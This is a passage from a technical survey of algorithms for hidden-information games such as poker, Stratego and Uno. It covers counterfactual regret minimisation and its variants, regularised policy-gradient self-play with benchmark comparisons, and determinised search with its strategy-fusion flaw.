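R_T(I, a) = Σ_t [c_t(I, a) − Σ_b π_t(b | I) c_t(I, b)].

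Here t is the round number, from 1 to T. A program works through the whole game tree, calculating reach probabilities on the way down and values on the way back up. It then applies regret matching at every information set to get the policy for the next round.

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that these separate updates also control the regret for the game as a whole:

average total regret ≤ Σ_I max_a R⁺_T(I, a) / T ≤ ΔN√A / √T.

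N is the number of information sets the player has, A is the largest number of moves at any of them, and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs.

To see why the first inequality holds, suppose Ann replaces her policy with a fixed plan, one decision at a time, starting with the earliest. Each replacement changes her average score by the regret for the planned move, multiplied by the probability that her own planned moves lead to that decision. This probability is at most 1, so her total gain cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets.

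The average policy needs the same reach weights as in fictitious play.

### One update in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker, the game with a jack, queen and king from the discussion of bluffing, is small enough to work through by hand. After each player puts one chip in the pot, Ann can check or bet one more. If she bets, Ben can call or fold. If she checks, Ben can check or bet, and if he bets, Ann can call or fold. Unless someone folds, the higher card wins. At equilibrium, Ann loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

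Suppose both players start by choosing each option half the time. Ben holds the queen, and Ann has bet. She has either the jack or the king. Each of those deals has probability 1/6 and Ann bets half the time, so both situations have weight 1/12. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, while folding always loses one:

c(call) = 1/12 × 2 + 1/12 × (−2) = 0

c(fold) = 1/12 × (−1) + 1/12 × (−1) = −1/6

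Ben's current policy averages −1/12, so his regret is +1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding. Only calling has positive regret, so in the next round he always calls with the queen. The table shows the same calculation for all three of his cards.

| Ben's card | Value of calling | Value of folding | Regret for calling | Next policy | Equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/3 | −1/6 | −1/12 | Always fold | Always fold |
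| Queen | 0 | −1/6 | +1/12 | Always call | Call 1/3 of the time |
| King | +1/3 | −1/6 | +1/4 | Always call | Always call |

With the jack or the king, Ben has one correct reply whatever Ann does, and a single update finds it. His correct reply with the queen depends on how often Ann bluffs. At equilibrium, he calls just often enough to make Ann indifferent between bluffing with the jack and checking. Checking with the jack loses her one chip, provided she folds to a bet. Bluffing loses her two chips against Ben's king and earns 1 − 3x on average against his queen, where x is the probability that he calls with the queen. Her average result from bluffing is therefore −(1 + 3x)/2, which equals −1 when x is 1/3.

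Ann's policy also overshoots. After the first update she bets with every card, because betting does well against an opponent who folds half the time. In the second round Ben calls with both the queen and the king, so bluffing with the jack loses her two chips every time. The next update reduces her betting to 3/8 of the time with the jack and 3/4 with the king. She now bets half as often with the jack as with the king, whereas at equilibrium she would bet a third as often. The policies keep changing in this way while their averages approach equilibrium.

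Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, measured this progress by adding up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. The total was 0.047 chips after 100 rounds and 0.009 after 2,000. It first fell below 0.01 after 930 rounds. The formula above guarantees that level only after about 46 million rounds, so the bound is very cautious, at least in this game.

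Rawat also ran a version of fictitious play that treated the opponent's possible cards as equally likely, regardless of how the opponent had bet. The players' possible gains were still about 0.33 after 2,000 rounds. Ordinary fictitious play would converge in Kuhn poker, so this failure illustrates why the reach weights are necessary.

### Why Go programs do not need CFR

In Go, each information set contains a single situation, so the weight r(h) multiplies the value of every move equally and cannot change which move is best.

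CFR would still work for Go in principle. As with repeated best responses, the final moves settle first, wherever play keeps reaching them, and the earlier moves follow. CFR slowly approaches the result that backward induction calculates directly. A Go program can rely on an estimate of v(h), such as the one from AlphaZero's network, and doesn't need reach weights or an average policy.

### Equilibrium as a linear programme

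Hidden information does not in itself make an equilibrium hard to compute in a two-player zero-sum game. Before CFR, researchers usually solved such games as linear programmes, which are optimisation problems with a linear goal and linear constraints. Each unknown is the probability of a sequence of a player's own moves, which is the product of the probabilities that the player gives to the moves in it.

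Two kinds of constraint ensure that these numbers describe a real policy. The empty sequence must have x = 1, and at each information set, the values of x for the sequences that continue with each possible move must add up to the value for the sequence that led there. In the earlier averaging example, Ann's correct mixture gives 0.55 to continuing, 0.50 to continuing and then going right, and 0.05 to continuing and then going left. Dividing 0.50 by 0.55 gives the 91 per cent from that example.

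Ann's expected payoff is linear in either player's sequence probabilities when the other's are fixed. A standard technique called duality can therefore combine her choice and Ben's best reply into one linear programme. The programme grows in proportion to the game tree, and computers can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the programme's size.

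The obstacle is the size of the game tree, which has almost 10¹⁸ states in two-player limit hold'em. Zinkevich and colleagues report that researchers commonly reduced this to about 10⁷ by abstraction, treating similar situations as identical. Newer iterative methods had reached 10¹⁰ states, and CFR raised this to about 1.65 × 10¹².

For that calculation, Zinkevich and colleagues sorted the possible cards into ten groups in each betting round. In each iteration of CFR, they sampled one sequence of card groups for both players instead of covering every deal, which left 18,496 states to visit. Two billion iterations took less than 14 days on four processors. The resulting policy's exploitability was only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. This figure covers only opponents who also play the simplified game, so an opponent who distinguishes between hands in the same group might win more.

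### CFR+ and the solution of limit hold'em

In ordinary CFR, a move that does badly at first can build up a large negative regret, and the player won't try it again until many good rounds have cancelled that regret. In the Kuhn example, Ben's regret for folding the queen is −5/12 after two rounds. CFR+, described in Tammelin's *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014), resets every negative regret to zero after each round, so Ben can start folding as soon as folding becomes the better reply.

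CFR+ makes two other changes. The players take turns updating, so each responds to the other's newest policy. The average policy gives round t a weight of t, which reduces the influence of poor early policies. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* notes that this weighting is sound for CFR+ but that the proof does not carry over to ordinary CFR.

In one-card poker, the average policy from CFR+ needed less than a tenth as many rounds as ordinary CFR to reach the same exploitability. The speedup was smaller in Rawat's test on Kuhn poker, where the players' possible gains first fell below 0.01 after 340 rounds with CFR+ and 930 with ordinary CFR. Tammelin also found that the latest policy often comes close to equilibrium by itself, although the 1/√T guarantee applies to the average.

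CFR+ made it possible to solve two-player limit hold'em without grouping different hands together. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced that the game was "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means the solution covers play from the start of the game, and "essentially" means a small error remains. The best possible opponent could win about a thousandth of a big blind per hand from the resulting program, Cepheus. Zinkevich and colleagues estimate that detecting an advantage ten times as large takes more than a million hands. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the precision required, so detecting this one would take more than 100 million.

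*Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reports that the calculation took 68 days on 4,800 processors. The game has more than 10¹⁴ information sets, and storing the necessary numbers without compression would have taken 262 tebibytes. CFR+ helped because it produces many zeros, and a table with many identical entries is easier to compress. The solution also proved that the dealer has a substantial advantage, which poker players had long believed.

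### Discounting early mistakes

CFR+ removes old negative regrets, but old positive ones can also slow learning. Suppose a player has three moves that always score 1, 0 and −1,000. Playing each with equal probability gives an average score of −333, so after one round the regrets are 334, 333 and −667. The player immediately drops the worst move, but then treats the other two as almost equally good. The regret for the move that scores 0 then falls by less than 1 per round and takes about 470 rounds to disappear.

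Brown and Sandholm's *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) identifies this weakness in games where some moves are very costly mistakes. Discounted CFR shrinks the accumulated regrets before adding those of the latest round. At round t, it multiplies the positive regrets by

(t − 1)^α / ((t − 1)^α + 1),

and the negative ones by the same expression with a different exponent, β. A larger exponent preserves more of the past. Linear CFR, a special case, gives the regrets from round t a weight of t. In the three-move example, it would drop the move that pays 0 after about 30 rounds. One version of discounted CFR outperformed CFR+ in every game that Brown and Sandholm tested.

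Predictive CFR+ uses the fact that regrets often change slowly between rounds. Before choosing a policy, it adds the latest round's regrets a second time, as a forecast of the next round's. Like discounting, this can reduce the number of rounds needed, but each round still has to cover the whole game tree.

### Why Uno needs sampling

Uno's tree is far too large for even one complete round of CFR. Multiplying Zha and colleagues' estimate of 10¹⁶³ information sets by an average of 10¹⁰ situations in each gives about 10¹⁷³ situations. Li and Huang's poker program, which cuts its tree off at a limited depth (see the section on search), completes a round on more than a billion histories in about 50 milliseconds. At the same speed, one round of Uno would take about 5 × 10¹⁶² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Storing the results would also be impossible, since the observable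 universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Zha and colleagues therefore tested CFR only on Leduc hold'em, the smallest poker game in their toolkit. CFR beat an agent trained with neural fictitious self-play by 0.08 points a game and one trained with deep Q-learning by 1.25.

Monte Carlo CFR visits only part of the game tree in each iteration. In external sampling, the program tries every move for one player but samples the other players' moves and the cards. This requires a simulator that can return to an earlier point and try a different move. Outcome sampling plays a single game from start to finish, as an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does.

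Outcome sampling has to correct for the moves it did not try. It does this with an importance weight, which makes a result count for more if the program was unlikely to sample it. When the program samples the cards and the opponents' moves with their actual probabilities, those probabilities cancel. The estimated counterfactual value of a sampled move is then

ĉ(I, a) = u × (probability of the player's later moves under their policy) / (probability of sampling all the player's moves in the game),

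where u is the player's final payoff. Moves that the program did not sample receive an estimate of zero. The estimates are correct on average, but in long games they become extremely noisy.

If Ann makes ten choices in a game, each between two moves, and the program samples both moves equally often, a given sequence of her choices comes up at most once in 1,024 games on average. When it does, the program weights the result by 1,024, so a win counts as +1,024 for her last move and a loss as −1,024. In all other games, the estimate for that move at that information set is zero. With 20 choices, the weight exceeds a million. In two-player Uno with random moves, each player has roughly 22 turns. Turns with only one legal move do not increase the weight, but turns with more than two can increase it faster.

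### Neural versions of CFR

Sampling reduces the work in each round, but a table of regrets would still be far too large for Uno. Neural versions of CFR replace the table with a network that can estimate regrets for situations it has never encountered. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, describe several of these methods and present their own.

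Deep CFR, from 2019, stores sampled regrets from all past rounds in a large memory. In each round, it trains a new network on that memory to estimate the average regret for each move. The average works as well as the accumulated total because regret matching uses only the proportions between moves. A second memory and a second network track the average policy, as in neural fictitious self-play. Rawat gives Deep CFR's exploitability in flop hold'em, a shortened form of Texas hold'em, as 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The preferred version uses external sampling, so it needs a simulator that can revisit earlier positions.

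DREAM, from 2020, learns from single complete games and reduces the noise with a value network. If b is the network's prediction for a move, g is the estimated value of what actually followed and ξ is the probability of sampling the move, the new estimate is

b + (g − b) / ξ.

For moves that the program did not sample, the estimate is the prediction, b. Suppose b is 0.3 and the program samples the move half the time. If it samples the move and then wins immediately, g = 1 and the estimate is 0.3 + 0.7/0.5 = 1.7, where the ordinary method would give 2. If it samples another move, the estimate is 0.3 instead of 0. Because the importance weight multiplies only the error in the prediction, better predictions reduce the noise. The estimate remains correct on average even if the predictions are poor.

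ESCHER (2023) removes importance weights. It calculates regrets directly from a value network and uses a fixed policy to sample the moves of the player it is updating. According to Xu and colleagues, the method needs accurate values and therefore a lot of training time.

Long games cause a further problem for the networks. A counterfactual value includes the probability that the opponents and the deck bring play to that point. This probability shrinks with each move and varies enormously between information sets, so the network has to learn numbers of very different sizes. Xu and colleagues train their network on advantages instead, using the relationship

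counterfactual regret = advantage × Σ r(h).

Dropping the factor Σ r(h) keeps the numbers on a similar scale. It also gives every round equal weight at a given decision, even rounds in which the opponent rarely let play reach that decision.

Discounting and the reset to zero are also hard to combine with a method like Deep CFR, which learns from a memory of all past rounds. Each new total depends on the previous one after the reset, so the program can't reconstruct it by adding up old samples. Xu and colleagues keep only the latest round's samples and train the new network to match the previous network's output, after resetting and discounting it, plus the new advantages. Their programs use a value network in the same way as DREAM. They call the discounted version VR-DeepDCFR+ and the version that also predicts the next round's advantages VR-DeepPDCFR+.

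In most of the eight small games that Xu and colleagues tested, both versions approached equilibrium faster than either DREAM or Deep CFR with outcome sampling. They then trained all four programs on 100 million sampled games of flop hold'em and measured the programs' average winnings over 20,000 matches against five rule-based opponents.

| Program | Average chips won |
|---|---|
| Deep CFR with outcome sampling | −7.8 ± 1.4 |
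| DREAM | −2.0 ± 3.1 |
| VR-DeepDCFR+ | +11.6 ± 1.2 |
| VR-DeepPDCFR+ | +11.3 ± 0.9 |

Both new programs did much better than the older ones, but predicting the next round's advantages did not clearly help. The opponents ranged from cautious to aggressive, but they all followed fixed rules, so these winnings do not measure how much a worst-case opponent could win from any of the four programs.

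## Policy-gradient self-play

Fictitious play and CFR guarantee only that the average policy approaches equilibrium, but policy-gradient methods such as PPO keep just the current policy. After each batch of self-play games, the agent adjusts its network slightly to make moves with positive estimated advantages more likely and those with negative ones less likely. According to Rudolph and colleagues, many researchers believed that such generic methods could not work in games with hidden information.

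### Why simple gradient self-play circles

In matching pennies, Ann wins 1 if the two coins match, and Ben wins 1 if they differ. Let p be the probability that Ann chooses heads and q the probability that Ben does. Ann's average payoff is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1),

and Ben's is the opposite. A gradient step moves each probability in the direction that raises that player's payoff, by an amount proportional to the slope. The slope is 4(q − ½) for Ann and −4(p − ½) for Ben. With a step size of ⅛, Ann adds half of q − ½ to p, while Ben subtracts half of p − ½ from q.

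Suppose Ann starts by playing heads with probability 0.6 and Ben with probability 0.5. Ann can't gain by changing her probability, because Ben is equally likely to play heads or tails. Ben can exploit Ann's preference for heads, so he drops to 0.45. Ann then follows him towards tails and moves to 0.575, while Ben goes on to 0.40. By the time Ann reaches 0.5, Ben strongly prefers tails, so she keeps moving past it. Ben then turns back towards heads, and Ann eventually follows him again.

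On a graph of p against q, every step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium at (½, ½), so by Pythagoras' theorem each step ends farther from the equilibrium than it began. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but cannot turn it inward. Even with steps a tenth as large, the distance grows by 17 per cent on each circuit.

In matching pennies, Ann's better choice changes whenever Ben's probability of playing heads crosses one half, so the gradient for her policy reverses direction. The final moves of a Go game do not cause this problem, because their values are fixed and every gradient step pushes the policy in the same direction.

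Regularisation damps the circling by pulling each policy towards a fixed reference. For example, after every gradient step, Ann and Ben might each move a fifth of the way back towards choosing heads half the time.

| Step | Ann, no pull | Ben, no pull | Exploitability, no pull | Ann, with pull | Ben, with pull | Exploitability, with pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
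| 4 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Without the pull, Ben is always choosing tails by step 16. With it, the players spiral inward, and their latest policies approach equilibrium without averaging. The example is favourable because the reference policy happens to be the equilibrium. In most games nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, and the pull shifts the final policy away from it.

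### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, studied a general form of this method called magnetic mirror descent (MMD). At each decision, the new policy is the π that maximises

Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

The first term is the expected value of the player's move, where q(a) is the estimated value of move a. The second is the pull towards a reference policy ρ, the "magnet", with strength α. The third limits the size of the step by penalising distance from the current policy πₜ, and a smaller η means a smaller step. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two policies differ:

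KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / ρ(a)).

It is zero when the policies are identical. The update has an exact solution, in which π(a) is proportional to

[πₜ(a) ρ(a)^(αη) e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+αη)).

When the policy stops changing, π(a) is proportional to ρ(a)e^(q(a)/α). If ρ gives every move the same probability, this is the softmax formula, and the players are in a quantal response equilibrium, where they choose better moves more often but never with certainty.

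The version of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors doubles the stakes shows how α affects the result. Its equilibrium is 0.4 for rock, 0.4 for paper and 0.2 for scissors. With equal probabilities as the reference, MMD settles on these policies instead:

| Strength α | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability | Steps guaranteed to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.427 | 0.306 | 0.267 | 0.228 | About 3 |
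| 0.2 | 0.424 | 0.371 | 0.205 | 0.040 | About 70 |
| 0.05 | 0.407 | 0.393 | 0.200 | 0.008 | About 1,100 |

The last column follows from a theorem of Sokota and colleagues, which shows that MMD converges if η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff, here 2. Each step then divides the remaining KL distance to the settled policy by at least 1 + ηα. A weaker pull therefore makes the settled policy less exploitable but requires smaller steps, which slows learning.

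Softmax fails in this game when applied to the correct equilibrium values, because they are all zero. MMD avoids the problem because the values at the policy it converges to differ slightly. At α = 0.05, scissors is worth about 0.035 less than rock, and dividing that difference by α makes rock about twice as likely as scissors.

The theorem covers games in which the players each make one choice at the same time. It also applies to longer games if the program updates the probabilities of whole sequences of moves. Reinforcement learning agents update each decision separately. That method converged in Sokota and colleagues' experiments, but the researchers did not prove that it always converges.

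### Weakening the pull

To get close to equilibrium, a program can start with a strong pull toward the reference policy and large steps, then reduce both together. Sokota and colleagues trained the Stratego program Ataraxos this way. Alternatively, a program can keep the pull constant and let the reference policy slowly follow the current one. In four small games, including Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, Sokota and colleagues found that both methods matched or outperformed ordinary CFR, but CFR+ did best.

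Gradually weakening the pull towards equal probabilities can fail when most available moves are bad. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players must cross a small grid to reach the square for their choice. Anyone who runs out of time forfeits, which is worse than losing. A strong pull makes the agent wander and forfeit. By the time the pull is weak enough for the agent to reach the squares reliably, it is too weak to make the agent mix its choices, so the agent settles on nearly always playing the same one.

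Maidment and colleagues replaced the fixed reference with a running average of the network's own past weights. As the agent stops forfeiting, the reference does too, so the pull toward it can stay strong. This version learned the game within 2 million steps, while an agent with a steadily weakening pull made no progress for about 7 million steps. In an uneven rock-paper-scissors game without the grid, the two agents performed about equally well by the end.

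### PPO with an entropy bonus

PPO is much older than MMD, but the two have similar parts:

| Purpose | MMD | PPO with an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Score more | Expected value of the player's moves | Estimated advantages of the moves played |
| Stay random | Penalty for distance from the reference policy | Bonus for entropy |
| Avoid large steps | Penalty for distance from the current policy | Clipping, which removes the incentive to change a move's probability by more than a set proportion |

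When the reference policy ρ gives each of n moves equal probability, KL(π, ρ) equals log n minus the entropy of π, so the penalty in MMD has the same effect as the entropy bonus in PPO. The two methods then differ mainly in how they limit the size of each step.

PPO nevertheless did badly in the first comparison with MMD. Sokota and colleagues trained both methods on phantom tic-tac-toe and a 3×3 version of Hex with hidden stones. MMD became steadily harder to exploit, while PPO did not reliably improve. But the researchers had tuned MMD's pull and step size and left PPO at the default settings of RLlib, a software library. Rudolph and colleagues list RLlib's default entropy bonus as zero, so PPO would have had nothing to damp the circling.

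### R-NaD and DeepNash

DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program from 2022, was the first prominent success for regularised self-play. It used regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD). Holeček and Lisý (2026) explain in *NashDreamer* that R-NaD modifies the game's rewards by subtracting a penalty for straying from a reference policy, in a way that keeps the game zero-sum. The agent trains on this modified game for a while, then makes its current policy the new reference and starts again.

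These resets remove the need to weaken the pull. In the rock-paper-scissors game with doubled stakes, suppose α stays at 1 and the agent solves each modified game exactly. Starting from equal probabilities, exploitability falls from 0.333 to 0.228 after one round and 0.080 after two, then rises to 0.114 in the third because the policy overshoots. But the KL distance to equilibrium falls by more than 40 per cent in each of the first five rounds. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *NashPG* that, in an idealised form of the procedure, this distance shrinks every time until the policy reaches equilibrium.

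DeepNash played Stratego at a human level without searching ahead during games, even though each side can arrange its hidden pieces in more than 10³³ ways. The best human players remained stronger than AI agents until Ataraxos. DeepNash showed that an agent could learn a game with this much hidden information using only its current policy and a reference policy. It was still unclear whether the particular design of its training algorithm, R-NaD, was necessary.

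### A benchmark with 7,000 training runs

Rudolph and colleagues proposed the "policy gradient hypothesis" that suitably tuned generic methods such as PPO do at least as well as neural methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. They suspected that earlier comparisons had given PPO too small an entropy bonus, partly because nobody expected PPO to work.

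Another weakness of earlier tests was that most researchers measured exploitability only in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information sets. In larger games they usually played agents against each other, but the results can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five larger games, usually in 30 to 90 seconds. It represents policies by the probabilities of sequences of moves, as the linear programmes for poker did, and so needs about a thousandth of the space of the full game tree.

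| Game | Game states | Information sets | First player's average result at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | +0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | +1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | +0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | +0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | +0.550 |

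In liar's dice, the players roll in secret and take turns making higher claims about all the dice until one challenges the other. In the four board games, players can't see their opponent's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in the ordinary versions but loses the turn in the "abrupt" ones. In ordinary Dark Hex, the first player can always win with a fixed plan, so they don't need to randomize their moves despite the hidden information.

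The researchers tested seven algorithms:

| Algorithm | Based on |
|---|---|
| NFSP | Fictitious play |
| PSRO | Double oracle |
| ESCHER | CFR |
| R-NaD | Regularised rewards with a changing reference |
| PPO | Generic policy gradients |
| PPG (phasic policy gradient) | Generic policy gradients, with extra training phases for the value network |
| MMD | Generic policy gradients with a pull towards a reference |

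For each algorithm and game, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings and trained each combination three times for 10 million steps, making 5,250 runs in total. They then trained the five best combinations for each algorithm and game ten more times from new random starting points. These 1,750 additional runs keep a lucky result in the first stage from deciding the comparison. The whole experiment took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

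None of NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD outperformed PPO, PPG and MMD, which were roughly level with each other. NFSP and R-NaD came close in some games but usually did worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO found the equilibrium of ordinary Dark Hex in some runs, but in phantom tic-tac-toe, half of its settings ended with an exploitability above 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. Training each PSRO response 20 times longer made the results worse. Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking.

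The entropy bonus had a large effect on the results. The generic methods did best on average with a coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A researcher who ran PPO with these defaults would therefore probably have concluded that it does not work in these games.

### How far the benchmark can be trusted

Rudolph and colleagues do not consider their hypothesis proved. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only one method from each older family, although dozens of variants exist, especially of PSRO. All the methods were probably still improving after 10 million steps, so a slower one might have caught up later.

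The researchers also tuned methods that they expected to lose, and the last author, Samuel Sokota, is one of MMD's creators. They acknowledge this problem and published their code and the results of every run, but the methods did not have equally favourable starting points. Tuning for PPO, PPG and MMD began with an entropy coefficient of 0.05, based on Sokota's earlier work with MMD. Most of NFSP's settings started from an example for Leduc hold'em, a far smaller game. ESCHER did not have this disadvantage, because its creators had chosen many of its initial settings for phantom tic-tac-toe and a larger Dark Hex board.

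Fan and Farina later obtained better results with PPO, PPG and MMD than the benchmark had, so the benchmark's tuning of these methods could have been better.

Another possible objection is that the chosen games involve little or no exploration with sparse rewards, as *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) points out. An agent in tic-tac-toe soon wins by accident, but in Generals.io, PPO had to start with an easier version of the task.

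### Later comparisons

Several later experiments support the benchmark's main result. *NashPG* uses PPO with R-NaD's idea of resetting the reference policy. Yu and colleagues trained the best responses in NFSP and PSRO with PPO instead of Q-learning, which gave both methods a better chance than Rudolph and colleagues had. Both still often learned more slowly than NashPG. In four games where exploitability was measured exactly, NashPG reached similar or lower exploitability than every rival. In matches of liar's dice, Battleship and no-limit hold'em, it beat NFSP, PSRO and R-NaD. It beat MMD at hold'em and was about level with it in the other two games.

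Yu and colleagues also investigated why R-NaD had done badly. They kept its modified rewards and resets but replaced its unusual policy-update rule with PPO's. This could make results worse in the smallest games, but in larger games it removed much of the gap between R-NaD and NashPG, which suggests that the update rule, rather than the resets, had hurt R-NaD's performance.

*Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) compared methods on a small auction game with about 6,655 states. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007, and PPO was competitive, though its results varied with the random starting point. NFSP's exploitability fell only from 1.83 to 1.16 over its 300,000 games. A simpler deep policy-gradient method stalled at about 0.37, so policy gradients alone do not guarantee a good result.

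Other results favour the older or more specialised methods. In *BluffJAX*, Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) found that PPO tended to oscillate in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, but did better in both games as the best-response learner inside NFSP. This comparison depends heavily on the size of the entropy bonus, which strongly affects PPO.

Holeček and Lisý compared MMD with R-NaD in two larger games by training PPO opponents to exploit each finished policy. Each reported figure is the sum of the gains these opponents found against both players, and the true exploitability could be higher.

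| Game | MMD | R-NaD |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel (a bidding game) with 13 cards | 0.73 ± 0.08 | 0.36 ± 0.29 |
| Battleship on a 5×5 board | 1.02 ± 0.15 | 1.16 ± 0.18 |

R-NaD was clearly ahead in Goofspiel, but the ranges for Battleship overlap. MMD used the same generic settings in both games, so tuning might have improved its results. Even so, the Goofspiel result shows that generic methods do not always beat R-NaD.

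Xu and colleagues, who work on neural CFR, criticise policy-gradient methods for being sensitive to their settings. The benchmark's results on the entropy bonus support that criticism. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern for MMD, R-NaD and NashPG. Too weak a pull leaves training noisy, and too strong a pull leaves the policy far from equilibrium or slows progress towards it. Setting α = 0.2 worked well for all three in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, and a weakening schedule is not always needed. *FootsiesGym* (2026) reports that, in a fighting game, PPO did about equally well with a fixed entropy bonus and with one that shrank during training.

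### Does hidden information require special algorithms?

The benchmark is strong evidence that a neural agent does not need to compute best responses, track regrets or learn an average policy, since PPO can succeed without them. The Generals.io agent reached superhuman play by using PPO against only its current self. But PPO works in these games partly because a strong entropy bonus keeps the policy random. This bonus, which is often small or absent in single-agent problems, serves the same purpose as the pull in matching pennies, so hidden information still changes what the training method needs.

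CFR is also still far more accurate when a program can go through the whole game. When Rudolph and colleagues ran discounted CFR for 512 rounds, its exploitability was 0.0010 in abrupt Dark Hex and 0.0004 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. The corresponding figures were about 0.08 and 0.09 for VRPO, and 0.19 and 0.29 for exact fictitious play. CFR's weakness in the benchmark therefore comes from the sampling and neural networks that large games require.

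Uno is too large for exact CFR, so PPO with a carefully tuned entropy bonus is a sensible first choice for the two-player game, although no theorem guarantees that it will approach equilibrium. The theory behind MMD does not apply to games with three or more players, but an entropy bonus may still help in practice, as it did in Patwa's experiments with four-player Big 2.

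## Searching ahead when the cards are hidden

AlphaZero's search uses the network's value estimates to find better moves than the network would choose alone, and training then teaches the network to choose those moves without searching. The improved network makes the next search stronger. To use this cycle in card games, a program needs a search that can start from a position it cannot fully see.

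### Searching random deals as if the cards were open

The simplest method is determinised search, also called perfect information Monte Carlo. The program deals the unseen cards at random, consistent with everything it has observed, and searches the resulting game as if every hand were face up. It repeats this for many deals and plays the move with the best average value.

Sampling deals has worked well in practice. Ginsberg's bridge program GIB, introduced in 1998, used this method to reach roughly the level of human experts when other bridge programs were weak. But Frank and Basin (1996), in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, used bridge to argue that the method must fall short of the best play, no matter how many deals the program samples. They traced the failure to two separate problems.

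A small card game shows the first of them. Ben holds one card, which is red or blue with equal probability. Ann can stop and score 0.5, or continue and guess the colour of Ben's card. She scores 1 if she is right and −1 if she is wrong.

| Ann's plan | Ben's card is red | Ben's card is blue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Continue and name red | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Continue and name blue | −1 | +1 | 0 |
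| Continue, as determinised search values it | +1 | +1 | +1 |

In each sampled deal, the search treats Ben's card as if it were face up, so Ann always names the right colour. Continuing is then worth 1 and looks better than stopping. In the real game she cannot tell the two deals apart, so she has to name the same colour in both, and continuing is worth 0. The search has combined two plans into one that Ann cannot carry out. This error is known as strategy fusion, and sampling more deals would not remove it.

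Strategy fusion also makes the search assign no value to information. Suppose Ann could give up 0.1 to look at Ben's card before deciding. Looking would be her best option, with a value of 0.9, but the search would still rate continuing without looking higher, because every card in a sampled deal is already visible. For the same reason, it assigns no value to Ann hiding her own cards.

The second problem is non-locality, which Coin Toss illustrated. The right move can depend on options the opponent has already turned down, and those options lie outside the part of the game tree that the program searches.

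### When the shortcut still works

Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling*, asked why this flawed method plays so well. They pointed out that strategy fusion changes the chosen move only if a better alternative exists. If Ann lost 0.5 by stopping in the example above, the search would still overrate continuing, but continuing would be the right choice.

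The researchers generated small artificial games, eight moves long, and played determinised search against an equilibrium policy computed with CFR. They varied how often the final move could still change the result, how strongly the game favoured one player, and how quickly play revealed the hidden information. The search did worst when the final move often decided the game. In such games, a player who can see everything nearly always finds a winning move at the end, so the search treats the earlier moves as unimportant.

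Trick-taking games such as bridge suit determinised search better than poker does, because each play puts a card face up and rules out many possible deals, whereas betting in poker does not directly reveal any cards. Long and colleagues also measured how much determinised search loses in skat, a German trick-taking game for three players. About 15 per cent of games were still undecided with three tricks left. In 3,000 of those endings, determinised search lost an average of 0.42 tournament points per deal compared with a CFR solution. Averaged over all deals, the loss was 0.063 points, or about 11 points over a tournament of 180 deals. Luck typically moves a player's score by hundreds of points in such a tournament. The measurement covers only the last three tricks, though, so it is weak evidence about mistakes earlier in the deal.

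Uno lies somewhere between skat and poker. Every card played becomes public, but every draw adds a hidden card, and the colour a player chooses for a late Wild can decide the game, much as Ann's guess does in the example.

### One tree for all the deals

Information-set tree search addresses strategy fusion by keeping a single tree for all the sampled deals. Each point in the tree represents what a player knows. For each simulation, the program deals the hidden cards again, follows moves legal in that deal, and adds the result to averages shared across all the deals. In Ann's game, naming either red or blue would win in about half the simulations and lose in the rest. Both would average 0, so the program would correctly stop.

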